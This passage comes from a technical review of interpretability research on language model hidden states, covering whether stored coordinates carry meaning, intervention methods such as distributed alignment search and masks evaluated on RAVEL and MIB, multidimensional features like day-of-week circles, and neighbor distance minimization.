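The coordinates assigned to a concept also change with depth. In the earlier version, the sets registered for a concept in two non-adjacent layers shared only 4.2% of their combined coordinates, no more than chance would predict. This fits poorly with the newer result that one list of sign concepts, built from the output matrix, works about as well as separate autoencoders after layers 19, 25 and 32 when the classifier can use 50 concepts. The two experiments built their sets differently, so they could both be right, but a claim such as "coordinate 847 carries animal" would hold for one layer at most.

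### Low pairwise information is not joint independence

To support reading coordinates separately, Nalagatla and colleagues measured how much information the signs of two coordinates share. Across 1,000 random pairs per model, the average ranged from 0.0003 to 0.0036 bits out of a possible 1 bit, and the largest value for any pair was 0.073 bits.

Coordinates can look independent in pairs even when larger groups of them are not. If a and b are independent random signs, then any two of a, b and ab are independent, but together they determine the third. With thousands of coordinates, far more such relationships are possible, and testing pairs would detect none of them.

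Small dependencies between signs also add up. The mutual information between two nearly independent signs is about ρ²/(2 ln 2) bits, where ρ is their correlation. The average for Qwen 3.5-4B in running text, 0.0009 bits, therefore corresponds to a typical correlation of 0.035. But 2,560 coordinates form 3.3 million pairs. The participation ratio is a standard estimate of how many dimensions a set of vectors effectively uses. For D coordinates with equal variance and typical correlation ρ, it is D/[1 + (D − 1)ρ²]. This gives about 610 for Qwen 3.5-4B, less than a quarter of the 2,560 that independent signs would give.

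The coordinate values can be far more constrained than their signs. *Off-Axis, On Purpose* (Oskin, 2026) measured the participation ratio of hidden states in models the size of GPT-2 small, which have 768 coordinates. The ratio fell to roughly 10 in the middle layers and rose to 70 or more at the end.

Nalagatla and colleagues accept part of this. They claim "functional" rather than statistical independence, meaning that combining coordinates in more complicated ways does not help detect concepts. Their evidence is that a small neural network never beat logistic regression, a linear probe, by more than 0.01 AUC once both had at least 200 examples of the concept. Logistic regression already averaged more than 0.997 AUC with that many examples, which left almost no room for improvement. Since logistic regression weighs all the coordinates together, its success shows that the concepts are linearly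 readable, which would be true in any basis.

### Would random axes work as well?

Related words tend to have similar hidden states, and similar vectors tend to agree in sign on any set of axes. This could explain most of the results without the stored coordinates being special.

Take two vectors separated by an angle θ, and pick an axis at random. Whether their signs agree on that axis depends only on its projection onto the plane containing the two vectors. As this projection turns through a full circle, the vectors have opposite signs for a fraction θ/π of the turn, so

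P(same sign) = 1 − θ/π

Unrelated vectors in a high-dimensional space are close to perpendicular, so their signs match on about 50% of axes. At 60 degrees, the signs of two vectors match on about 67%. With 2,560 axes, that is about 1,707 matches instead of 1,280. The standard deviation for unrelated vectors is √(2,560 × 0.25) ≈ 25, so the difference is about 17 standard deviations. Even at 85 degrees, a pair would match on about 71 more axes than unrelated vectors, or nearly 3 standard deviations. Counting matching signs would therefore detect related words in almost any basis.

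A simple model suggests that random axes could also produce high scores for single coordinates. Suppose the vocabulary's values along each axis have a standard deviation of 1, and their average varies from axis to axis, also with a standard deviation of 1. Suppose also that animal tokens lie at 60 degrees to one another after this average is subtracted. If the distributions are normal, about 6 of 2,560 random axes would score 0.85 or more, and about 90 would pass the 0.75 threshold. These assumptions are illustrative, and real hidden states may not satisfy them, but the results are close to those for Gemma, where the best coordinate averaged 0.877 and a median of 41 coordinates passed the threshold.

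Predicting tokens from signs alone doesn't require special axes either. If a vector's entries are normally distributed, its cosine similarity with its list of signs is √(2/π) ≈ 0.80, so the signs preserve most of its direction. Keeping only the signs of the 800 entries largest in magnitude, out of 2,560, and setting the rest to zero raises the similarity to 0.86. In Gemma and Qwen 3.5-4B, using only those 800 signs also improved the predictions. A vector of random numbers shows the same rise in similarity, so the improvement doesn't establish Nalagatla's inference that the smaller coordinates act as noise.

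The match is not perfect for the two wider models. Keeping 800 signs would lower the similarity slightly, to 0.78 and 0.74, yet their first-choice accuracy rose. Their largest coordinates probably hold more of the vector's length than a normal distribution would predict, as the outlier dimensions described earlier would suggest.

Restoring signs after damage raises the same issue. The researchers corrupted the subject of a factual question, then restored the coordinates' original signs at one early layer while keeping their corrupted sizes. This recovered a median of 94% to 100% of the lost probability of the correct answer across eight models, while random signs lowered that probability further. However, restoring every sign also restores most of the vector's direction, whichever axes are used.

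Other controls have the same weakness:

- **Random weights.** An untrained model has not learned that "dog" and "horse" are related, so their vectors have no reason to be similar. Sign detection should fail there on any axes.
- **Probe weights.** For 91% to 98% of a concept's registered coordinates, the weight in a trained probe had the sign that the method expected. This is natural for a linear probe, which gives a positive weight to a coordinate that tends to be higher for the concept. Rotating the data would rotate the weights too, and they would probably still agree.
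- **Shuffled signs.** Randomly rearranging the signs reduced next-token accuracy to zero. But it produces an unrelated vector, so it tests whether the pattern matters and not whether the axes do.

The study's replication of *Toy Models of Superposition* comes closest to testing the method on arbitrary axes. The rotation argument also applies to that network's hidden layer, so the task favors no particular axes, although the optimizer might have. Sign counting still found all 41 features that the network stored in 20 dimensions, and it worked as well as projecting onto each feature's true direction.

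A direct test of whether the stored axes are special would take little work: multiply all the saved hidden states by the same random rotation, take the signs again, and rerun the method with the same tokens and thresholds. Neither version of the study includes this control. If the scores of the best single coordinates fell from about 0.87 to the chance level of 0.64 to 0.69, the stored axes would clearly be special. If the scores hardly changed, the method would be measuring similarity, and the stored coordinates would be just a convenient set of axes. Repeating the test with several rotations, with and without subtracting the vocabulary's average, would also show how much the scores depend on coordinates that have mostly the same sign across the whole vocabulary. No independent replication or reply seems to have appeared yet.

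### Evidence about the axes from other studies

*Partially canonical axes in large language model representations* (2026) reports a control of this kind for a different question. It measured how well the coordinates of language models match those of other models, and how well they match recordings from the language areas of human brains. Rotating the axes further generally worsened the match. In nearly every comparison, the stored axes matched better than a random rotation but worse than the best possible alignment.

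Comparisons between training runs initially seem to suggest the opposite. *Polymorphism Is Rotation* (2026) compared models with the same architecture but different training runs. A sparse autoencoder trained on one model failed on another, but a single rotation between the two sets of hidden states restored most of its accuracy. In Pythia models, the autoencoder explained 85% to 99% of the variance after the rotation. The study found this rotation statistically indistinguishable from a random one.

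This rules out coordinate 17 having the same meaning in every training run, but coordinates may still have separate meanings within one run. If two models stored the same concepts in single coordinates but in a different order, the map between them would be a reordering. A random reordering is about as far from the identity as a random rotation, and its eigenvalues are spread almost as evenly. The study used these two measures to compare the map with a random rotation, so its results can't easily distinguish a rotation from a reordering.

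Oskin found that models can work with many different frames. Two models trained from different seeds held their concepts in frames about 90 degrees apart, even after he aligned the directions they used for output. In another experiment, he built a fixed rotation into the middle of the network before training, and 25 runs with 13 different rotations reached the same quality. He also trained the model to adopt a random basis chosen in advance, with no loss in performance on later tasks.

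Although a model can use almost any frame, ordinary training may still favor its stored axes somewhat, because Adam treats them differently from other axes. *Partially canonical axes in large language model representations* reports an intermediate result consistent with this. The result suggests that a random rotation would lower the Bag of Dims scores to some extent, but it doesn't show how much of the detection would survive.

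## Intervention studies: whether one aspect can be changed alone

Probes and sign counts show what a researcher can read from a hidden state, but the model may not use that information. What one layer adds to the hidden state usually stays there, so a property used in layer 3 may still be readable in layer 10 even if no later layer uses it. A property can also be readable only because it correlates with another one that the model does use. To test whether the model uses a property, researchers change part of the hidden state and see how the output changes.

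### Coordinates that predict grammar and coordinates that control it

Antverg and Belinkov ran this kind of test using the coordinate rankings from their probing study. For every word in a sentence that had a given property, such as tense, they changed the k highest-ranked coordinates of its hidden state in multilingual BERT and let the remaining layers predict the word. They wanted the model to predict a different form of the same word. For tense, "makes" should become "made", while "prepared" would be an error because it is a different word.

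They first set coordinates to zero, and in most cases could zero about 400 of the 768 in layer 2, or 200 to 300 in layers 7 and 12, without changing the predictions. When BERT made errors, it mostly predicted common words such as "and", or meaningless punctuation once they had zeroed 600 to 700 coordinates. BERT could see the original word in these tests and only had to reproduce it, so much of the hidden state may have been redundant for the task.

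Their other method pushes the hidden state toward a different value of the property. If μ_z is the average hidden state of words with value z, and z′ is the new value, each selected coordinate i changes by

αᵢ(μ_z′,ᵢ − μ_z,ᵢ)

where αᵢ falls from 8 for the top-ranked coordinate to 0 for the lowest-ranked. Moving 50 coordinates for Spanish gender in layer 2 made 49% of predictions wrong, and 37% of all predictions were the right word with the wrong gender. Zeroing the same 50 coordinates made only 1% of predictions wrong, none of them in the intended way.

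As Antverg and Belinkov moved more coordinates, the share of intended changes leveled off, but unrelated errors kept increasing. The table gives the share of intended changes at the point where it leveled off, with the number of coordinates in parentheses:

| Property | Layer | Linear ranking | Gaussian ranking | Probeless ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English tense | 2 | 39% (60) | 26% (150) | 38% (30) |
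| English tense | 7 | 37% (50) | 34% (70) | 34% (30) |
| English tense | 12 | 51% (60) | 41% (120) | 46% (30) |
| Spanish number | 2 | 28% (110) | 19% (100) | 35% (60) |
| Spanish number | 7 | 26% (50) | 20% (40) | 25% (30) |
| Spanish number | 12 | 23% (150) | 16% (140) | 40% (80) |
| Spanish gender | 2 | 29% (50) | 25% (80) | 37% (50) |
| Spanish gender | 7 | 29% (50) | 31% (50) | 33% (30) |
| Spanish gender | 12 | 26% (130) | 16% (110) | 35% (60) |

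The Gaussian ranking had worked best for probing small sets of coordinates, but here it produced fewer intended changes than the linear ranking in eight of the nine cases. Probeless was usually the weakest ranking for probing, yet it had the highest share of intended changes in five cases and never needed more coordinates than either of the other two. Antverg and Belinkov conclude that the information a model encodes overlaps with the information it uses but is not identical to it.

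They also conclude that Probeless is better at selecting coordinates the model uses. This is less certain because the way the comparison is set up favors Probeless. The intervention moves each coordinate in proportion to the same difference between averages that Probeless uses for its ranking, so the top Probeless coordinates move farthest. The linear ranking probably benefits too, since in most cases it shared more coordinates with Probeless than the Gaussian ranking did. A fairer test would move every set of coordinates by the same total distance.

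### Learning which subspace to swap

A push of eight times the average difference can also take a coordinate far outside its normal range. Activation patching copies values that the model actually produced for another input, which reduces this problem. Distributed alignment search (DAS), introduced by Geiger and colleagues in 2023, uses patching to train a subspace, so the aspect doesn't have to line up with the stored coordinates. Suppose that a researcher is looking for the part of a hidden state that holds a city's continent. The search works as follows:

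1. Run the model on "Paris is in the continent of" and on "Tokyo is a large city". Record the hidden state at the last token of each city's name, h for Paris and h′ for Tokyo.
2. Multiply both hidden states by the same rotation matrix, which is random at first.
3. Replace the first k rotated coordinates for Paris with those for Tokyo.
4. Rotate the result back, insert it into the Paris prompt and run the remaining layers.
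5. Compare the prediction with the intended answer, "Asia", and adjust the rotation by gradient descent to make that answer more likely. The model's own weights stay fixed.

The researcher repeats these steps with many pairs of cities. Only the first k rotated axes affect the result. If they are the rows of a matrix W, the hidden state after the swap is

h + WᵀW(h′ − h)

In the two-coordinate example from the start of the report, the direction for tense is (1, 1)/√2. Suppose we take the hidden state of a past plural word, (√2, 0), and replace its component along this direction with that of a present singular word, (−√2, 0). The result is (0, −√2), the hidden state of a present plural word, so only tense has changed. Copying the first stored coordinate between the same two words changed both tense and number.

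A related method, differential binary masking, instead learns one number for each stored coordinate, which determines whether to copy that coordinate from the other input. It penalizes copying many coordinates. DAS could in principle find any solution that a mask of the same size can, because coordinate axes are also directions. But DAS has far more freedom to fit the training data. With 512 dimensions out of 4,096, it learns about 2.1 million numbers, while a mask learns 4,096.

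### Results on RAVEL

Huang and colleagues built the RAVEL benchmark to compare such methods on entities with several attributes. It covers cities, Nobel laureates, verbs, physical objects and occupations. Cities, for example, have a country, continent, language, latitude, longitude and time zone. The researchers chose entities and prompts on which Llama 2 7B, whose hidden states have 4,096 coordinates, averaged at least 94% accuracy. They tested each method separately on entities absent from its training data and on familiar entities in new prompts.

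A method's overall score is the average of Cause (how often the target attribute changes as intended) and Iso (how often the other attributes stay the same). A method that left the hidden state unchanged would score roughly 50%, because its Iso score would be near 100% and its Cause score near zero.

DAS trains only for Cause, so its training doesn't penalize changes to other attributes. Huang and colleagues therefore introduced a multi-task version that also trains the subspace on prompts such as "People in Paris speak", where the answer should remain "French" after the swap. They extended the mask in the same way.

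| Part swapped | Overall: new entities | Overall: new prompts | New cities: Cause | New cities: Iso |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole hidden state | 40.5% | 39.5% | – | – |
| Principal components | 39.5% | 39.1% | 42.2% | 35.2% |
| Sparse autoencoder latents | 48.6% | 46.8% | 23.7% | 81.9% |
| Subspace found by a probe | 48.8% | 50.9% | 46.2% | 51.6% |
| Masked coordinates | 52.2% | 49.8% | 61.0% | 52.6% |
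| Masked coordinates, multi-task | 53.7% | 53.9% | 59.9% | 63.8% |
| DAS | 56.5% | 57.3% | 73.0% | 51.3% |
| DAS, multi-task | 60.1% | 65.6% | 57.1% | 89.8% |

Multi-task DAS did best, mainly because it changed other attributes less. For new cities, it raised Iso from 51.3% to 89.8% but lowered Cause from 73.0% to 57.1%. Multi-task DAS also clearly beat the multi-task mask, so at least some attributes are easier to change separately along rotated directions than in sets of stored coordinates.

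The sparse autoencoder's overall score was no better than leaving the hidden state unchanged. When the target was a new city's language, for instance, it scored 91.8% on Iso but only 5.0% on Cause. The test was hard for the autoencoder, though, because the latents to swap were selected with a probe, while the masks and DAS were trained on interventions.

Comparing probes with interventions also supports the distinction between encoded and used information. At layer 7, a linear probe identified the continent of unseen cities with 96% accuracy. At layer 16, where the researchers tested interventions on cities, swapping the subspace found by a probe-based method changed the continent in the model's output only 21.0% of the time, compared with 86.4% for DAS. The gap is not purely a measure of unused information, because the layers differ and the researchers chose the size of the probe's subspace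 for its overall score rather than for Cause alone. Still, it shows that a successful probe can be a poor guide to what will change the output.

Some successful subspaces were large. Multi-task DAS could score well with about 4% of the dimensions, but for most attributes the two versions of DAS did better with 512 or 2,048 dimensions. Larger subspaces generally raised Cause and lowered Iso. If all six city attributes needed 2,048 dimensions, their subspaces would have to overlap heavily, since six separate ones would need three times the dimensions in the hidden state.

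### Attributes that resist separation

Ordinary DAS often changed a city's continent and time zone along with other attributes. For example, intervening on its continent subspace also changed the time zone 62% of the time, partly because many time zone names, such as "Asia/Shanghai", begin with the continent. Multi-task DAS mostly avoided these side effects and also separated language from continent.

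Two pairs of city attributes remained difficult to separate: country and language, and latitude and longitude. All five supervised methods had trouble with these pairs, so the cause is unlikely to be a quirk of one training objective.

The average Iso score can hide such failures. When a method changes one city attribute, it should leave five others unchanged. A method that always changed the language along with the country, but never changed the other four, would still have an Iso score of 80%. Multi-task DAS scored 82.7% for country.

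Failure on such a pair also does not prove that the model stores the two attributes together. A model might store a city's country in a separate subspace and then compute the language from it, so changing only the country would also change the language. This explanation seems less plausible for latitude and longitude, which Huang and colleagues describe as only weakly correlated. But both are numbers, so the model may use some of the same directions to produce them.

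The results for verbs are harder to interpret. For new verbs, ordinary DAS changed the past-tense form as intended 92.0% of the time (Cause) but left the other attributes unchanged only 11.9% of the time (Iso). For multi-task DAS, the Cause score was 1.2% and the Iso score was 88.4%. The attribute tested here is the past-tense form of a specific verb, such as "expanded" for "expand", rather than tense in the sense used earlier. Almost every verb has a different past-tense form, so transferring that form amounts to transferring the verb itself, and its definition and pronunciation would change too.

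Attributes with few values could be much easier to change alone. Multi-task DAS changed gender 78.0% of the time and preserved the other attributes 93.4% of the time for Nobel laureates who were not in its training data.

Separation also depends on layer depth. When the target attribute was a city's country, the Iso score of multi-task DAS rose from about 0.5 at layer 8 to 0.8 at layer 16. Subspaces from earlier layers did not work well on new cities.

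### Giving sparse autoencoders a fairer test

*SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025) adapted RAVEL to compare sparse autoencoders. The paper describes the goal as making the model place Paris in Japan while still giving French as the language spoken there. This is one of the hardest cases, since country and language were difficult to separate in Llama 2 7B.

Their version encodes Paris and Tokyo with the autoencoder, replaces some of Paris's latents with Tokyo's, and decodes the result into a hidden state. A multi-task mask learns which latents to replace, so interventions now guide the selection, as they do for DAS. The test uses three attributes of cities (country, continent and language) and three of Nobel laureates (country of birth, field and gender).

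Multi-task DAS combined with a mask, used as a reference for what supervised training can achieve, scored 87%. This figure is not directly comparable with the much lower scores on Llama 2 7B, because the test leaves out several difficult attributes, including latitude and longitude.

Autoencoders tended to score higher when more than 400 latents were active for each token. Researchers usually prefer 20 to 200, a range in which earlier work found latents easiest to interpret. Karvonen and colleagues suggest that allowing fewer active latents may force several concepts into one latent. If so, the autoencoders that are easiest to interpret are not the best for changing one aspect at a time.

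After changing the latents, researchers often add back the error, which is the part of the hidden state that the autoencoder fails to rebuild, so that nothing else changes. In this study, adding it back reduced both Cause and the overall score, the latter often by about 2 points. The error from the Paris prompt may still contain information about Paris, which would work against the change.

### Stored coordinates, latents and rotations in MIB

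SAEBench leaves open whether latents are better units than coordinates. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) compared the two directly in *MIB*, the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark. They trained masks over stored coordinates, principal components and the latents of public autoencoders, with the same kind of supervision for each, and compared the results with DAS.

Researchers first specify a simple model of how the task works, with variables such as a city's continent. They then change a variable in that model, swap the corresponding part of the language model's hidden state, and record how often the two models give the same output. For the RAVEL attributes, the output should change for only half of the prompts, so an intervention that changed every output or none would score around 50%.

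The table gives the average over layers, with the best layer in parentheses:

| Part swapped | Gemma 2 2B: continent | Gemma 2 2B: country | Gemma 2 2B: language | Llama 3.1 8B: continent | Llama 3.1 8B: country | Llama 3.1 8B: language |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DAS | 75% (85%) | 57% (67%) | 62% (70%) | 75% (83%) | 58% (64%) | 63% (70%) |
| Masked coordinates | 66% (71%) | 53% (65%) | 54% (58%) | 68% (80%) | 53% (59%) | 58% (64%) |
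| Masked components | 63% (70%) | 47% (53%) | 50% (56%) | 62% (74%) | 48% (54%) | 53% (57%) |
| Masked latents | 64% (72%) | 49% (56%) | 53% (59%) | 64% (72%) | 50% (57%) | 55% (57%) |
| Whole hidden state | 48% (62%) | 49% (57%) | 45% (56%) | 53% (62%) | 47% (53%) | 47% (57%) |

Mueller and colleagues conclude that latents are no better than stored coordinates for this purpose, and their results support this. They compared the two in 16 combinations of model and variable across all tasks. Coordinates had the higher average over layers in all 16. At the best layer, latents scored higher in only three, each time by one point.

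In a reading test in *SAEBench*, by contrast, latents identified concepts more accurately than stored coordinates did. The two results are compatible because a single latent may detect a concept better than a single coordinate, while a trained mask can combine as many coordinates as are needed to change an attribute.

The strength of the masks is therefore weak evidence that individual coordinates have separate meanings. The benchmark has no baseline that applies a mask to randomly rotated coordinates, so it doesn't test whether the stored axes are better than arbitrary ones. Principal components, which are one particular rotation, usually did somewhat worse, but that is little evidence about rotations in general. DAS has a clearer advantage over masks, with the higher average in 17 of 18 combinations, which include two for the small model Qwen 2.5 0.5B.

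DAS could also separate steps in a calculation. In multiple-choice questions, Mueller and colleagues distinguished the position of the correct answer from its letter. Suppose the correct answer is fourth in one question and second in another, and the two questions label their options with different letters. Copying only the position from the second question into the first should produce the letter of the first question's second option, while copying the answer's letter should produce the letter used in the second question. At the best layer of Gemma 2 2B, DAS transferred the position 93% of the time, compared with 84% for masked coordinates and 65% for masked latents.

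The search failed on two-digit addition, where the proposed variable was whether to carry a one. When the model computes 17 + 25, for example, swapping in "no carry" from 30 + 47 should change the answer from 42 to 32. DAS reached only 65% at the best layer of Llama 3.1 8B, and no method did better than chance in Gemma 2 2B. Mueller and colleagues suggest that the models may not use such a variable, or may represent it in a way that no linear subspace captures. The failure shows that DAS does not find a subspace for every variable a researcher proposes.

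According to *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025), later entries to the benchmark that used nonlinear functions in training brought substantial improvements. This may mean that some aspects are separable only after a nonlinear transformation, in which case looking for a subspace is too restrictive. But because nonlinear functions are more flexible, they can also fit patterns that have little to do with how the model works, just as a more complex probe can memorize words.

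### Changing the output through a dormant pathway

The main objection to DAS is that a swap can have the intended effect even if the model never uses the subspace in that way. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, show how this can happen. They combine two perpendicular directions:

- A **disconnected** direction differs between the two inputs, but nothing later in the model reads it.
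- A **dormant** direction could change the output, but has the same value for both inputs.

Swapping along the disconnected direction or the dormant direction alone does not change the output. Swapping along a direction halfway between them does, because a difference along the disconnected direction then causes a change along the dormant one.

For example, suppose that a component has two coordinates. The first is 1 when a name comes first in the sentence and −1 when it comes second, but no later layer reads it. Later layers do read the second coordinate, which is 0 for every normal input. The two possible states are then a = (1, 0) and b = (−1, 0). Swapping from a into b along v = (1, 1)/√2 gives

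b + (v · a − v · b)v = (−1, 0) + √2 · (1, 1)/√2 = (0, 1)

The second coordinate is now 1, a value it never has in normal use, and this can change the output exactly as intended. DAS training would favor this direction because its objective depends only on the output. Yet replacing the component's entire state with *a* would change nothing, since the second coordinate would still be 0. It is therefore a warning sign when replacing a subspace has a strong effect but replacing the whole component has none.

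Makelov and colleagues argue that the problem is likely to be common in the hidden units of MLPs. Each MLP in GPT-2 small has 3,072 hidden units but writes to only 768 coordinates, so at least 2,304 dimensions of its hidden activity are disconnected from later layers. They found an example using sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave an apple to", which the model should complete with "Mary". DAS found a direction in one MLP that seemed to encode the position of the names, although earlier work had found that this MLP contributes almost nothing to the task.

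The MLP may really represent the position twice, in two subspaces whose effects normally cancel. The algebra is the same whether or not it does. Makelov and colleagues consider such a double representation unlikely, because the same would have to be true of nearly every MLP between two components that communicate a feature.

They do not reject subspace patching altogether. In the same task, they used DAS to find a single direction for position in the residual stream, and further experiments on the model's mechanism supported it. They argue that the residual stream is less prone to the illusion. One likely reason is that the output matrix reads from the whole hidden state, so few directions, if any, are completely disconnected. The RAVEL tests discussed above all used the residual stream, so the objection is less serious for them. It could still apply, because a direction can serve as the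 disconnected one even if it is only irrelevant to the tested answers.

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), several of whom developed DAS, responded in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*. They argue that the technical definition of an illusion is too broad because even intuitive and desirable explanations can meet it, so a test based on it could reject explanations that Makelov and colleagues would accept. Wu and colleagues also attribute the illusions seen in practice to how Makelov and colleagues trained and evaluated their subspaces, but agree that the examples have advanced the field.

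Even if splitting a direction into disconnected and dormant parts does not prove an illusion, the worked example shows that a successful swap alone cannot rule one out. Researchers also need to check whether the subspace varies in the relevant way on normal inputs and whether later components use that variation.

### What a trained subspace is evidence of

A swap that works on entities that were not in the training data, preserves the other attributes and passes these checks is good evidence that a separable subspace exists. It is much weaker evidence that the model uses that subspace as a unit.

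The size of the subspace may be mostly an accident of training. Adding a direction doesn't change the score if the two inputs have the same value along it, because the swap is then unchanged, or if the direction has no influence on the tested answers. A 512-dimensional subspace for continent could therefore contain only a few dimensions that matter, and many different subspaces could score equally well.

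The researcher's choice of attribute also affects the result. Suppose that a model represents regions such as Western Europe and East Asia, and works out the continent from them. Copying the region from Tokyo to Paris would change Paris's continent to Asia, so a search for a continent subspace could succeed even though region is the more natural unit. Iso would reveal this only if the tests included another attribute that depends on region. Iso covers only the attributes on the researcher's list, so intervening on a subspace with a perfect score could still change the model's answers about a city's population or climate.

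## Dividing the hidden state into subspaces without labels

For the interventions in the last section, researchers first chose an attribute, such as a city's continent. If a hidden state has natural parts, a search might find them without a list of attributes. The search needs some idea of how large a part can be, because some features need more than one direction.

### Features that need more than one dimension

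Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, give a test for whether a feature with several dimensions is really one feature. They call it reducible if some rotation and shift splits it into two parts, a and b, in either of these ways:

- **The parts are independent**, so that p(a, b) = p(a)p(b). The latitude and longitude of places might be an example.
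- **The feature is a mixture**, which means that b is zero for some share of the inputs, and those inputs need fewer dimensions. A code that gives every breed of dog its own axis is an example.

A feature is irreducible if no rotation and shift can split it into two statistically independent parts or show it to be a mixture with a lower-dimensional component. Real data rarely meets these conditions exactly, so Engels and colleagues use two scores. The separability index is the lowest mutual information between the two parts across all rotations. The mixture index is the largest share of points that lie close to zero along some direction, after a suitable shift.

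Suppose a model places the seven days of the week evenly around a circle, with day k at (cos 2πk/7, sin 2πk/7). If all days are equally common, the two coordinates share at least 1.95 of the 2.81 bits needed to identify the day, however one rotates the axes. A straight line can pass through at most two of the seven points, so the mixture index is 29%. The index would be 86% for seven dog breeds on separate axes, because the six other breeds all have a value of zero on the poodle axis. The circle is therefore close to irreducible, unlike the breeds.

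Engels and colleagues looked for such features with sparse autoencoders. An autoencoder tends to represent a circle with many latents that point to different places on it, because rebuilding a point from two fixed directions would usually require both to be active, which the sparsity penalty discourages. Neighboring latents have similar directions, so grouping latents by similarity can recover the whole circle. The researchers then rebuilt hidden states from one group at a time and examined the resulting shapes.

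Engels and colleagues found circles for days, months and years of the 20th century in GPT-2 small, and for days and months in Mistral 7B. The three GPT-2 groups ranked 9th, 15th and 28th out of 1,000 on a combination of the two scores. The researchers did not know why they found so few other interpretable examples, but gave two possible reasons: there may not be many such features, or most of them may have more than two dimensions.

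### Testing the circles for days and months

To test whether a circle in the data is something the model uses or just a by-product, Engels and colleagues gave models questions such as "Two days from Monday is". Mistral 7B correctly answered 31 of 49 questions about days and 125 of 144 about months, and Llama 3 8B correctly answered 29 and 143. GPT-2 also has the circles but correctly answered only 8 and 10, so a circle alone does not show that a model can calculate with it.

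For the other two models, the researchers fitted a linear map from the top five principal components to a circle. They then moved the hidden state for "Monday" to the point for another day and set everything outside the circle's plane to its average over all the questions. In early layers, this changed the answer almost as much as replacing the entire hidden state, and usually more than replacing all five components. In Mistral, they also tried points inside and outside the circle. The answer depended mainly on the angle, which depends on both coordinates of the plane.

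The plane that the autoencoder found worked nearly as well. In layer 8 of Mistral, the average difference between the scores of the original answer and the intended one was −2.01 with this plane and −2.58 with the fitted one (lower means a stronger effect). When the researchers reused both planes in layer 6, the autoencoder's still gave −2.32, while the fitted one gave 0.03. The plane found without labels therefore seems less tied to the particular layer and prompts.

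Averaging out everything outside the plane shows that the plane is sufficient for these questions. Other parts of the hidden state may still encode the day, and the change may also affect other aspects of a text.

### Curved features in newer work

Several studies from 2025 and 2026 suggest that other features also form geometric shapes, as days and months do. *Hypothesis-Driven Feature Manifold Analysis in LLMs via Supervised Multi-Dimensional Scaling* (Tiblias, Bigoulaeva et al., 2025) compared possible shapes for features related to time and found circles, lines and clusters. These shapes were stable across model families and sizes but changed with the context. *Geometry of Ordinal Representations in Language Models* (2026) reports that representations of bracket nesting depth and table column number follow curved lines, with over 90% of the variance along one principal component in middle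 to late layers.

The most elaborate shape found so far may be a sphere. In *Sky sphere representation in language models*, Berdnikov and Liokumovich (2026) decoded a map of the night sky from the hidden states of open models with about 100 billion parameters. The median error on objects left out of the fit was as low as 12 to 21 degrees, depending on the model. A sphere spans three dimensions, so no single direction or plane could contain it.

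Models also appear to use such shapes. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (2026) reports that moving hidden states gradually from one value to the next changes the output smoothly, for example in the name a model gives to a color code. *The Shape of Beliefs* (2026) examines how Llama-3.2 represents the mean and spread of a series of numbers, and reports that the required probe direction rotates as the mean changes. The paper hypothesizes that changes in mean and spread occupy independent subspaces.

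These features are still linear in the sense that each lies in a subspace of a few dimensions, but they affect which unit of analysis is appropriate. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (2026) studies how a model decides where to break a line of text, and notes that the same structure can sometimes be described as either many discrete features or one continuous curve. The discrete description breaks the mechanism into many small pieces. A method that finds whole subspaces could keep each curve together.

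### How neighbor distance minimization works

Huang and Hahn designed neighbor distance minimization (NDM) to divide the entire hidden state into such subspaces, using only recorded hidden states. With the settings that worked best on GPT-2 small, the steps are:

1. Multiply every hidden state by a rotation matrix R, and cut the 768 rotated coordinates into 24 blocks of 32.
2. For each hidden state and each block, search about 410,000 recorded hidden states for the nearest neighbor, comparing only the numbers in that block.
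3. Adjust R by gradient descent to reduce the average distance to these neighbors, and repeat.
4. After 20,000 steps, and at regular intervals from then on, estimate the mutual information between every pair of blocks and divide it by the pair's total number of dimensions. Merge pairs that exceed 0.04, and continue training R.
5. Stop when no pair exceeds the threshold.

Training can only change which directions belong to the same block. It cannot reduce the distances by shrinking the data, because a rotation preserves lengths. Merging is necessary because nobody knows in advance how many dimensions each part needs.

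The two-coordinate example from the start of the report shows why the distances are informative. Each stored coordinate takes three values (√2, 0 and −√2), while each rotated coordinate takes two. If small random differences between words blur these values equally in every direction, the rotation reduces the average distance to the nearest neighbor by about a third, because the same number of words cluster around fewer values. When a block mixes properties, its points are spread over more combinations of values, so they lie farther apart.

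### Why smaller distances mean less dependence

The distances are also related to entropy, since tightly clustered points are easier to predict. The dependence among all S blocks together is called the total correlation:

C = H(X₁) + … + H(X_S) − H(X₁, …, X_S)

Here H(X₁) is the entropy of the first block, and the last term is the entropy of the whole hidden state. A rotation does not change the last term, so a rotation that lowers the entropies of the blocks also lowers C. In the example, the stored coordinates have 1.5 bits of entropy each and the whole hidden state has 2, so C = 1.5 + 1.5 − 2 = 1 bit. After the rotation, C = 1 + 1 − 2 = 0.

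This argument is only approximate for NDM. The standard estimate of entropy uses the logarithm of the distance, but NDM minimizes the distance itself because adding the logarithm did not help in early experiments. Low estimates of mutual information between each pair of blocks also do not rule out dependence among three or more blocks.

Huang and Hahn first tested NDM on their toy networks, whose feature groups occupy perpendicular subspaces. It recovered the correct number and sizes of the subspaces in the two smaller networks and came close in the two larger ones. In one network with four groups, it was clear which blocks to merge, because blocks that belonged together shared at least 0.49 of mutual information per dimension and every other pair shared less than 0.03.

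The gap will not always be this clear in natural language, so a method that looks for independence can miss parts that can be changed separately. In the earlier case where tense and number agree three-quarters of the time, the two coordinates can be changed separately but share 0.09 bits per dimension, so NDM with a threshold of 0.04 would merge them. Huang and Hahn expect the same problem with a city's country and continent, so they did not use RAVEL to look for separate attributes.

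### A test with known variables in GPT-2

Huang and Hahn checked the blocks in a language model using two tasks that earlier researchers had traced through GPT-2 small. One is the Mary and John task from the last section, where the model should complete the sentence with the name that has appeared only once. The other uses prompts such as "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17", where the model should give higher probability to endings above 32.

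They ran five tests in layers where, according to the earlier work, the model has finished gathering a piece of information but not yet used it. The information was the previous token, the position of the repeated name (tested in two layers), the repeated name itself, or the last two digits of the starting year. In each test, they swapped one block at a time with its value from a prompt where that information differed, and measured the effect Δ on the output.

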